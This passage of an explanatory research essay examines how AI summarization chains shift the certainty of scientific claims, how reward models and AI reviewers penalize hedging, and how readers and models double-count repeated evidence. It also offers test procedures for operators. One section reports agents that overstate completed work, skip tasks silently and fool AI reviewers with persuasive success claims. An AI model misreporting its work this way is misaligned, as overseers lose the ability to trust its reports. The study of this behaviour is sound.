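The second study by Ghafouri and Ferrara is much better evidence on certainty because it varied how certain the starting text was. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link "speculative" to one that called weight loss "a biological certainty". On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2.

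After 100 steps, all ten texts averaged close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts had risen by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive had fallen by 1.3 to 2.6. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The texts that began as assertive still scored slightly higher, ending at 4.54 compared with 4.29 for those that began as hedged.

Ghafouri and Ferrara note that the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones, and suggest that the model has an implicit norm against overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the most assertive texts had further to move. All the texts ended in nearly the same place, and the most assertive one started 2.8 points from it, compared with 2.0 points for the most hedged.

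The scores also conceal how different the final texts are. Ghafouri and Ferrara print one that began as hedged and one that began as assertive, and they no longer make the same claim:

- The hedged original said that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", leaving the effect on weight uncertain. The final text cites "recent research" and says that people's savings in calories are "typically offset" by eating more later in the day.
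- The assertive original called it an "irrefutable fact" that replacing sugar causes weight loss. The final text says only that people use sweeteners to help them reduce calories and manage their weight.

The first of these is a familiar kind of claim strengthening, because "might" has become "typically" with no new evidence. It also contains a small fabrication, because the original mentioned only "scattered observations". The second avoids overclaiming by omitting whether sweeteners work. An assertiveness score can therefore miss differences in content between two texts that have become more similar in tone.

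### How readers rated the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each study and showed them either the original texts or the final ones. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. This difference mostly reflects what the chain had deleted. The final version omits the number of jobs the project would create, for example, so a reader who chose "This information was not provided" was right about the text but received no credit. Readers also rated the shorter, final version as giving them less of the information they needed.

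With the sweetener texts, readers preferred the final versions on every measure of quality. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Hedged text: original | Hedged text: final | Assertive text: original | Assertive text: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
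| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the last row that readers perceive the final texts as more confidently written. But that statement was about whether the confidence was *appropriate*, and no statement was about how confident the text sounded. Their reading is particularly unlikely for the assertive text, because by their own scores the chains made such texts less assertive. Readers probably just disliked the overclaiming in the original.

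The originals were also easy to improve on. In one, it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives" to sugar. Few researchers write like that, so readers might not prefer a chain's output to an ordinary abstract. Each group also saw only one final text of each kind, out of the hundred that the runs produced.

Readers of the final hedged text were slightly less willing to use sweeteners (2.53 against 2.93), though the difference could be due to chance. Ghafouri and Ferrara treat this as a sign that the text sounded authoritative but wasn't persuasive. It may equally have persuaded readers, since its message by then was that sweeteners don't help much. This possibility is more worrying for someone relying on a pipeline, because the message had changed and readers trusted the text more than the original.

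### A two-state model of lost hedges

A simple calculation helps explain why some chains keep drifting and others settle. Suppose a claim is either hedged or unhedged. At each step, a hedged claim has a 20% chance of losing its hedge, and an unhedged one has a 5% chance of gaining one. The 20% matches how often Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the hedge from the X-ray sentences in one step. The 5% is an assumption, kept small because reversals were rare.

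If *u* is the share of claims without a hedge, the share after one more step is

0.95*u* + 0.20(1 − *u*) = 0.20 + 0.75*u*

This share stops changing when *u* equals 0.20 + 0.75*u*, which happens at *u* = 0.8. Each step leaves three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.8. Claims that all start with hedges therefore reach the following share after *n* steps:

share unhedged = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

After five steps this gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.237), or about 61%, and the figure approaches 80% with more steps. Belem and colleagues observed 40%. Rare reversals don't explain the gap, because removing reversals from the model would raise its prediction to 67%, further from the observed value.

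Part of the problem is that the two percentages describe different groups. The model's 61% is a share of claims that began with a hedge, but the observed 40% is a share of all 800 X-ray sentences, and the team chose only 400 of those for their uncertain wording. If only these 400 could become stronger, the chance of losing a hedge would have to be 40% per step to produce 20% overall. The table compares the two versions of the model, both with a 5% chance of regaining a hedge.

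| Steps | All sentences hedged, 20% chance of loss | Half the sentences hedged, 40% chance of loss | Observed for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 31% | |
| 3 | 46% | 37% | |
| 5 | 61% | 42% | 40% |
| Limit | 80% | 44% | |

The second version fits well but is too simple to be literally true. Belem and colleagues' models strengthened only 25% to 30% of the most tentative X-ray sentences in one rewrite, so some of the strengthening must have been in sentences with few hedges or none. The judge could also mark a sentence as stronger when "could" became "may", which would be no change under the model.

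The table shows why treating the steps as independent predicts too much strengthening. The calculation behind the 61% gives every claim the same risk at every step, but some hedges are easier to drop than others. The model drops those early and tends to keep the hedges that survive the first step, so the risk among the remaining claims falls.

The scientific findings support the same conclusion. In the two-state model, a chain can level off after one step only if the chances of losing and regaining a hedge add up to nearly 100%, and then many claims would switch back and forth. Belem and colleagues found that claims rarely did. It seems more likely that the first rewrite puts the sentence into the model's own style, leaving less to change in later rewrites.

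An operator therefore can't calculate the total change after five steps by measuring only one. If two chains each strengthen 20% of claims at the first step, one could end with 20% strengthened and the other with 60%, depending on how much the claims differ and what the model does with its own wording.

### When agents see more than the previous text

In many pipelines, each system receives more than the previous system's output. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested chains in which every agent receives the original question and all the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for claims that reference facts did not support.

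In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so unsupported content became less common. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. When the team followed individual claims from one agent to the next, the problem grew worse in 7.3% of cases. In another 15.2%, the next agent deleted the claim or tried to correct something that was already right.

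These figures can't show that adding agents reduces errors. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama 3's score is identical to the third agents' average. Apparently each model always had the same position, with DeepSeek-V3 second. The last answers may have scored better because Llama 3 wrote them, and it might have done just as well alone.

Jamshidi and colleagues also did not measure expressed certainty. A chain can affect unsupported and overstated claims differently. An agent with knowledge of the subject can detect a false statement about photosynthesis, but without the study, it cannot detect that a "may" was dropped. Earlier answers would help only if one of them had kept the hedge.

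### When chains inflate and when they converge

Tentative text became more certain in both the X-ray chains and the sweetener chains. The sweetener chains also toned down confident text, while the X-ray chains weakened comparatively little of it. Both results are possible if a chain pulls texts toward a resting level of certainty, strengthening those that start below it and weakening those that start above it. In the two-state model with a 20% chance of loss, for example, the unhedged share rises from 0% toward 80% in a group of hedged claims and falls from 100% toward 80% in a group of unhedged claims. A researcher who tested only the hedged group would find inflation and miss the convergence.

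The resting level probably depends on the model and the instruction. When Gemini 3.0 Flash was told to share the important parts, the level was slightly above that of the text Ghafouri and Ferrara labeled "moderate", which says that sweeteners "typically" help to reduce calories. It may be higher for some models when they paraphrase, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite strengthened about a fifth of even the most confident scientific findings. Nobody has scored ordinary research abstracts on the same scale as the sweetener texts, so it is unknown whether most start above or below the resting level. Early and exploratory results are the most likely to start below it, because researchers tend to hedge them most.

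Convergence doesn't depend on the evidence, so the final wording reflects the chain more than the research, even when convergence corrects an extreme claim. A chain that weakens an unjustified "irrefutable fact" could also weaken a result that fifty experiments support, and it would strengthen a guess to about the same level.

An operator can test for this by writing two versions of the same claim, one heavily hedged and one firmly worded, and sending both through the pipeline many times. Dividing the difference in certainty at the end by the difference at the start gives a rough estimate of Perez and colleagues' *b*. In the sweetener study, the five more hedged texts began 3.06 points below the five more assertive ones and ended 0.25 points below, so only about 8% of the difference remained. If a pipeline's result is that low, readers can learn almost nothing from the wording of its final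 report about how certain the original researchers were. The operator has to pass that information along separately, for instance in a provenance record, which keeps a claim's source and evidence attached to it at every step.

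## Finding what rewards the stronger wording

To prevent a pipeline from strengthening claims, its operator needs to know why it happens as well as how often. A higher word limit could help if the model drops hedges to save space, but not if the model writes faithful drafts and an AI reviewer keeps choosing the boldest. Strengthening during writing has four plausible causes: a need to save words, imitation of a genre, training on human preferences, and the model's own belief in the claim. Each leads to a prediction that the operator can test.

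### Saving words

A model that has to shorten a text could drop phrases like "in this sample" and "the results suggest that" to save space. If this fully explained why claims get stronger, shorter rewrites would strengthen claims more often, and rewrites as long as the source would almost never strengthen them.

Belem and colleagues found the first pattern but not the second. They fitted a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once, to see what made a rewritten finding sound more certain. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, but rewriting a finding as news still increased the chance of strengthening after they accounted for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. Several models also strengthened about half of the findings whose news version was almost exactly as long as the source.

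The models chose these lengths themselves, and the sentences that kept their length may differ from the others in other ways. Asking the models for a fixed length would be a better test. Still, saving words is evidently one of several causes.

### Imitating a genre

Models learn from a great deal of science journalism, and a request for a news story may lead them to imitate it. If so, a model should change a finding's certainty more often when rewriting it as news than when paraphrasing it. All five models that Belem and colleagues tested did this. The increase was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than for gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3. Claude and Gemini tended to write "Scientists have" or "Researchers have", followed by a strong verb, while gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find".

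The lower distortion in X-ray reports also fits, because radiologists have well-established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, which a model could have learned. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that expressions of certainty and doubt vary by domain in training data, and suggests that models' use of them reflects this data as well as the models' actual uncertainty.

Imitating journalists can't explain everything, though, because the models also changed the certainty of many findings that they only paraphrased. They might have been imitating abstracts instead, since most machine-learning abstracts contain few or no hedges, but nobody in this study tested that.

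### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers often train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedged answers, this process could teach the model to drop hedges. The model would then strengthen claims more often after this training than before it.

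The best-known early evidence comes from a study of question answering by Zhou and colleagues (2024). According to Belem and colleagues' summary, models came to favor expressions of certainty after training on human feedback, and both reward models and human preference data penalized uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that the reward models scored plain statements above statements with boosters such as "clearly". Such a reward would favor "probes detect deception" over both "probes may detect deception" and "probes clearly detect deception".

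Newer reward models still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of them at or near the state of the art. They worded answers to test questions either directly or with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

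They also found a partial fix. They averaged a reward model's internal activity separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component before the model scored an answer. Afterwards, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions it had judged correctly and hedged answers on those it had judged wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

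A related fix for stated confidence worked less consistently. The team labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and whether the model had chosen correctly. At full strength, the fix raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A developer would have to tune the fix for each model.

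This research doesn't show that preference training causes claim strengthening in summaries. A reward model could penalize "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses the writer's own doubt about an answer, but accept "may" in a summary, which reports the researchers' doubt about a finding. Fein and colleagues also did not test whether models trained with these reward models learn the same bias. Belem and colleagues tested only models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they couldn't compare models before and after that training. The direction of the change also differed between models, and GPT-5.4 tended to weaken findings when writing news. If preference training does affect how strongly models word findings, the effect probably depends on the developer.

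### Believing the claim

How far the models supported a scientific finding had almost no relationship with whether they strengthened or weakened it. Belem and colleagues asked the models about each finding and combined their stance and confidence into a support score. The rank correlation between this score and the change in certainty was about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. It would be positive if the models tended to strengthen claims they believed and weaken those they doubted.

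Belief is therefore probably not the main cause, at least for findings like these, but familiarity might still matter. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may have seen similar scientific claims during training and replace the source's wording with a familiar, more confident version. The model would have no familiar version of an observation about one patient's chest. Familiarity explains the lower distortion in X-ray reports about as well as genre does, and the belief test does not rule it out.

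### When a reviewer chooses the draft

Many pipelines produce several drafts and have an AI reviewer choose one. This can strengthen claims even if the writing model has no overall bias. Suppose that 20% of its drafts strengthen a claim, and the reviewer chooses between two independent drafts. When only one of them strengthens the claim, the reviewer picks that one with probability *q*. The share of chosen drafts that strengthen the claim is then

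0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × *q* = 0.04 + 0.32*q*

If the reviewer has no preference (*q* = 0.5), the share stays at 20%. With *q* = 0.8, it rises to about 30%. If the reviewer had five drafts to choose from and always chose a strengthened one when it could, the share would rise to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

AI reviewers seem to prefer confident text to heavily hedged text. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, half of which had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions not to change any claims, numbers or citations. Six AI reviewers read one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The table's first two columns of figures show how often each version scored higher, and the remaining papers were ties.

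| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
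| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers preferred the confident version to the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini to 7 times as often for Claude. Average scores differed by less than one point, but that could change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. All six also rated the confident versions higher for soundness and evidence, although the experiments were the same. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English made little difference to the overall ratings, so the reviewers weren't simply reacting to any change in style.

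Some results were the opposite of what was expected, with Claude and Gemini rating the original papers higher than the confident rewrites. Rewriting itself may have made the papers worse. The rewrites also left out mentions of appendices, as instructed, which could have lowered their ratings.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini as reviewers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered all three models' ratings. Removing boosters from the confident versions lowered only Claude's ratings, while adding hedges to those versions lowered all three models' ratings. These results look more like a penalty for hedging than a reward for confidence, although the abstract says that reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric". A penalty for hedging would match what Zhou and colleagues found in reward models. The edits used word lists and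 simple rules, though, so some of the lower ratings may reflect awkward sentences.

The hedged versions also differed from the originals much more than the confident versions did. The originals contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers dislike heavy hedging, but weaker evidence that an ordinary paper would gain by dropping its few hedges. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about 0.1 points.

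It may be reasonable for a reviewer to mark down some of the hedged versions. In one of the printed examples, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess", which could suggest that the researchers did less. But whether the preference is reasonable hardly matters for a pipeline, because a reviewer that chooses between summaries without seeing the source can't tell a hedge the researchers wrote from one the summarizer added.

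### When agents oversell their own work

An agent that reports on its own experiments has no source text, so its report has to be compared with the log of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes agents that often claim to have done more than they did. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of a small research project without saying so in its report. When Greenblatt asked agents directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically said they hadn't.

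Separate AI reviewers helped, but they sometimes believed persuasive reports that an agent had succeeded when it had not. Runs in which the agent cheated could accomplish less and still look better. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is training on hard-to-grade tasks, where an agent can earn a reward by appearing to succeed.

This account draws largely on Greenblatt's personal experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, rather than on a controlled comparison. Greenblatt also gave the agents unusually difficult tasks with little supervision, and acknowledges that this probably made the problems more common or more visible. Greenblatt estimates a roughly 70% chance that the problems will greatly diminish within a year, but is less confident that overselling will.

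An AI company employee who replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* largely agreed but thought the agents were following simple learned habits rather than a strategy to deceive, and considered such habits easier to detect and measure. Another commenter said Opus 4.7, which came out a few days later, was better at finishing whole tasks. Someone else pointed out that people in large organizations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their competence, because this helps them get hired and promoted.

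One commenter had built a small training game that shows how a reward could produce overselling. The model has to link words that appear together in common phrases, and it can fool the reward model by insisting that its phrases are very common when they aren't. The game makes Greenblatt's explanation more plausible, but it can't show that the same thing happened when commercial agents were trained.

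Wei Dai instead raised the possibility that an AI system might try hard to solve alignment problems and still produce wrong solutions that look good to people and to itself. Better rewards for honest reporting would not fix that, because the system would already be reporting what it believed.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause in a particular pipeline, an operator can take about 200 claims with their sources, measure how often the pipeline strengthens them, and measure again after each of the changes below. With 200 claims per run, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

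1. **Length.** Ask for rewrites as long as the source, and check that the model complied. If it strengthens far fewer claims, the word limit was probably part of the cause.
2. **Genre.** Keep the length fixed and compare the pipeline's usual format with a plain paraphrase and a news story. Include some invented findings, which no model can have seen before. If the model strengthens these less often than similar well-known findings, familiarity may be a cause.
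3. **Model.** Keep the request fixed and try another model. Two companies' models differ in too many ways to isolate preference training, so test that with an open-weight model by comparing versions from before and after the training. The earlier version will probably need a few example rewrites because it may not follow instructions reliably.
4. **Reviewer.** Save every draft, including the rejected ones, and compare the share of strengthened claims in all drafts with the share in the chosen drafts. If 20% of all drafts strengthen a claim but 30% of the chosen ones do, the reviewer is adding to the problem. Choosing drafts at random should bring the share back to about 20%.

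## Counting the independent evidence behind repeated claims

Readers double count evidence when they mistake several reports of one study for several studies. This can make a claim seem better supported than it is even if every report is accurate, so comparing each report with its source won't reveal the mistake.

### One study counted three times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that probes can detect deception in language models generally. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is easiest to use with odds, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the probe study's result is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the reader multiplies the odds by 3. The new odds are 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%.

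If a study's result favors a claim 3 to 1, a reader who mistakes three summaries of it for three separate studies will multiply the odds by 3 three times instead of once. Claim strengthening can add a second error, because a reader of summaries that have lost their hedges may think the result favors the claim 10 to 1.

| How the reader counts the evidence | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| One study, 3 to 1 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
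| Three studies, each 3 to 1 | 0.25 × 3³ = 6.75 | 87% |
| One study, 10 to 1 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 71% |
| Three studies, each 10 to 1 | 0.25 × 10³ = 250 | 99.6% |

With these numbers, double counting inflates the reader's confidence more than the lost hedge does. Together, they leave the reader almost certain of a claim whose evidence comes from one benchmark and two small models.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several studies is correct only if the studies are independent. This means that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use the error in one study to predict the error in another. Three summaries of one study are not independent, because they share all of that study's errors.

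### When studies are only partly independent

Separate studies can share errors too. Ten teams might test probes on ten different models but use the same benchmark. If that benchmark labels some honest answers as deceptive, all ten results could be wrong in the same direction. Together, the ten studies provide more evidence than one study but less than ten independent ones would.

To put a number on this, suppose that *n* studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance *v*, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *r*. The average of the *n* estimates then has variance

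*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *v* ÷ *m*. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of studies = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten studies with *r* = 0.5, the effective number of independent studies is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more studies of the same kind barely raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 here.

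| Studies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten independent studies that each favored the probe claim 3 to 1 would raise belief in it from 20% to above 99.9%. If the studies were correlated at *r* = 0.5, together they would multiply the odds by only about 3^1.8, or 7.4, and raise belief to 65%.

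The formula assumes that the studies measure the same thing, that their errors are equally large and that every pair is equally correlated. Using it to update a belief, as here, also assumes normally distributed errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, attribute this version to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. They also worked out the exact answer for simple yes-or-no reports. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.70 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.88 the formula gives. Real studies also tend to cluster, such as several from one laboratory that share code, and a single *r* can't describe that well.

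The bigger difficulty is estimating *r*, because nobody can see a study's error without knowing the true answer. Studies agree both when they are all right and when they share a mistake, so their agreement isn't enough to determine *r*. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that reports alone can't reveal how independent they are. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, both give the answer yes to a question that began at even odds. The chance that yes is correct is 70% if the second report copied the first, and 84% if the two are independent. Anyone who sees only the reports has to give the same estimate in both cases, and will be at least 7 percentage points off in one of them.

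Bara also measured the correlation in an experiment, which was possible only because the data were invented. A small language model repeatedly read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, which each memo implied but did not state. A statistical rule then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%, so the number of estimates alone did not cause the drop.

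The model also tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. If the estimates had shared only the memo's error, *r* would have been about 0.33, and 32 estimates would have been equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. Bara's figures for both kinds of error imply an *r* of about 0.81 and an effective number of only 1.2. Someone who accounted for the shared memo but not for the model's repeated mistakes would still have been overconfident.

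Using different models may not remove this kind of error. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Conclusions from one agent's run are probably correlated too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports correlated errors across an agent's steps, as one would expect when each step builds on earlier output.

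### How people handle repeated evidence

A large group can agree based on very little evidence, even if everyone in it reasons well. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an informational cascade. People decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is usually right, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. If the first two people adopt, the third should adopt too, even if the third person's own hint points the other way. Nobody can then infer later people's hints from their choices, so the hundredth adopter adds no evidence.

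Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time, and anyone who is undecided follows their own hint. The first two hints are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the next person decides as if they were first. About 16% of cascades (9 ÷ 58) are therefore wrong, however many people join. In those cases, an outsider who counted 100 adopters as 100 hints would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

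Other models drop the assumption that everyone reasons well. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) describe persuasion bias, the failure to account for repetition in what one hears. In a group with this bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate. Something similar could happen in a research literature. For example, a reader who treated every citation path in Greenberg's amyloid network as separate support would give a single review enormous weight.

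Experiments show that many people make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid people for accurate guesses of how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw all four. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others.

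In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They had enough information to work out the original estimates, but anyone who averaged the numbers they saw would have answered 9.9, because A's 12 counted too heavily. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to give the better guess. Enke and Zimmermann point out that people who double count are right on average, but their beliefs move too far toward whatever the repeated source reported.

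In the version published in 2019, Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (corrected fully for the repetition) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Tripling the pay hardly changed the result (0.65), and people did not improve over ten rounds. In a simpler version of the task, though, the median fell to 0. This suggests that the main difficulty is noticing the repetition, and a pipeline can help by showing which reports share a source.

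### Whether language models discount copies

Tests from 2026 give mixed results for AI models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models, all now old, whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. Because the people did not exist, the models could rely only on the reports in the prompt. Each prompt contained either one report or three identical reports from different outlets, sometimes with a note that all three were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how many false claims each model accepted.

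| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that handled copies correctly would have about the same figure in every column. Llama and phi4 accepted claims more often after seeing copies, and the note made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have overcorrected in response to the note. With the note, it accepted claims less often after three copies than after a single report. The forced choice between true and false explains part of this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and none with the note, so it also double counted copies when the note was absent.

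Repetition may matter less when a model has better grounds for its answer. *CUE-R* (2026) duplicated a passage in the material for 60 factual questions, which changed whether Qwen-3 8B answered correctly on at most 6.7% of them. By contrast, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that, for controversial claims, paraphrased repetition changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of diverse documents did. New research claims are probably more like the controversial ones, since a model often has little else to judge them by.

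Shared evidence is harder to recognize in research papers than in reprinted news, because two papers from one clinical trial can have different titles and report different analyses. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a separate trial. When asked which of the latter two was independent, the model was right in all ten attempts. But when asked to judge the combined evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with two other medical topics.

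In two further topics, the researchers supplied study identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial. The error fell from four attempts in five to none in both topics, and the model still credited the separate trials. The instruction did not help two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. The test is small, and GPT-5.5's 15 errors on the first three topics came from repeating three prompts, so they should not be counted as 15 independent failures.

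Some newer models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly if the prompt states exactly how dependent they are. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 small puzzles, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated each report's reliability and the correlation between reports from the same source, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. With a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the three reports were certain to agree and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of 2.91.

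The team then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the later reports added nothing, but made its answers worse when the errors in a source's three reports were independent. In that case, Opus and Sol had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it their root-mean-square error was about 21 percentage points. Counting each source once is therefore a good rule when the later reports are copies, but not when they describe separate experiments from the same laboratory.

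These puzzles show that the best models can do the arithmetic. In a real pipeline, someone still has to find out which reports depend on each other, and labels in the text are a weak basis for that. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a message's claimed source changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

### A procedure for counting evidence

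The following steps are worth taking for any claim that a decision depends on.

1. **Group the reports by root source.** Follow their citations back, and use identifiers such as trial registration numbers where they exist. Do not rely on similar wording. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to the original, but none of the versions that AI models had rewritten. In one of Bara's tests, software that grouped reports by their text responded strongly to a change of wording and hardly at all to whether the reports came from one source or four. Keep any new details that a second report adds, but don't count it as a second study.
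2. **Count the root sources for and against the claim.** In the earlier example of a company's monitoring plan, five documents supported the claim that probes detect deception, but all five rested on study A. Study B found that a probe didn't work in a larger model. If A favors the claim 3 to 1 and B is independent and counts against it just as strongly, belief should stay at 20%. Counting the five documents as five studies, with B against them, would give 95%.
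3. **List the assumptions that the root sources share.** Common ones are a benchmark, a base model, a method of labeling answers and an AI grader. For each one, ask how many of the studies would be wrong together if it failed.
4. **Report both counts and the shared assumptions.** For the monitoring plan, this could read: "Five documents support the claim, all based on one study of two small models. One study of a larger model contradicts it."

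No one knows *r* precisely enough to give an exact effective number of studies, but it is useful to try a low and a high value. Four studies that share a benchmark count as 2.5 independent ones if *r* is 0.2, and only 1.2 if it is 0.8. If those two results would lead to different decisions, another study on the same benchmark is unlikely to settle which is right. With *r* at 0.8, a fifth such study would add about 0.01 to the effective number, while an equally precise study that shared none of the others' errors would add 1.

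## Keeping hedges intact when AI systems summarize

Counting root sources correctly doesn't help much if the summaries misstate what each source found. The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to preserve each source's wording. An operator can also restrict the model to a fixed vocabulary or, with more effort, check each summary against its source and reject any that changed the source's claim.

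### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested the easiest option by adding three instructions to their prompts, one after another: preserve the semantics of the text, do not hallucinate, and preserve the original degree of certainty. With all three, certainty distortion across their five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for findings rewritten as news.

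The instructions about semantics and hallucination reduced strengthening and weakening by similar proportions, so most of the bias toward certainty remained. Adding the instruction about certainty made strengthening and weakening nearly equally common, but around 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty of the claim.

Claims that are too strong and claims that are too weak balance out only for a reader who averages over many claims. Someone deciding whether to rely on a deception probe reads one claim about it, and if that claim is too strong, a weakened claim about another method doesn't correct it.

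Some of the remaining 40% are probably false alarms by the judging model. In its earlier trial, the model had a 13% false alarm rate and caught about 95% of deliberate changes. If it makes errors as often here, the true rate for paraphrases is about (40.1 − 13) ÷ (95 − 13), or 33%, down from 46% without the instructions.

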